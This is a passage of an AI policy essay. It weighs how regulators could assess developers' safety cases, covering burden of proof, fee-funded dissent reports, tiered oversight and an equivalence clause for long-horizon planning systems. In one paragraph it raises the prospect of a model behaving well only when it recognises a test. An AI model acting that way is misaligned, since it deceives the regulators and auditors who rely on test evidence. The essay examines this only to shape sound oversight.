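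Regulators may also lack the skill to judge a complicated proof. The workshop participants feared that agencies would accept firms' analyses too readily or depend on outside experts, and that firms would fall into "legitimate self-delusion" about their own models. Even the specialists who investigated the Hugging Face attack could not fully trust the AI agents that did much of their analysis. Regulators may not have access to the AI models they need to examine. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers to examine models as a gap in regulation.

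The regulator could charge applicants a fee and use it to hire an independent team to write the dissent report. It could also refuse any case it does not understand, because the applicant bears the burden of proof. This would favour simple arguments, such as those based on a credential's limits, over complicated ones about a model's character. The regulator would reject some safe systems as a result, and their owners would have to keep paying for clerks. That cost is easier to justify for large payments than for small ones, which is another reason to use tiers.

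The hardest objection is that the proof may depend on the same behavioural tests that made people want a design mandate. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a safety case built on test results will contain the same error. The regulator can refuse to accept behaviour alone and require evidence from permissions, training records and gradual use with the gate still in place. That could eventually be enough for the payments assistant, because the bank can cap the loss and auditors can count the mistakes. But nobody can yet supply comparable evidence for the long-term planners that Cohen and colleagues want to forbid. An equivalence clause for those systems would either amount to a ban or let developers through on proof that nobody can check, so a legislature that accepts their argument should leave the clause out.
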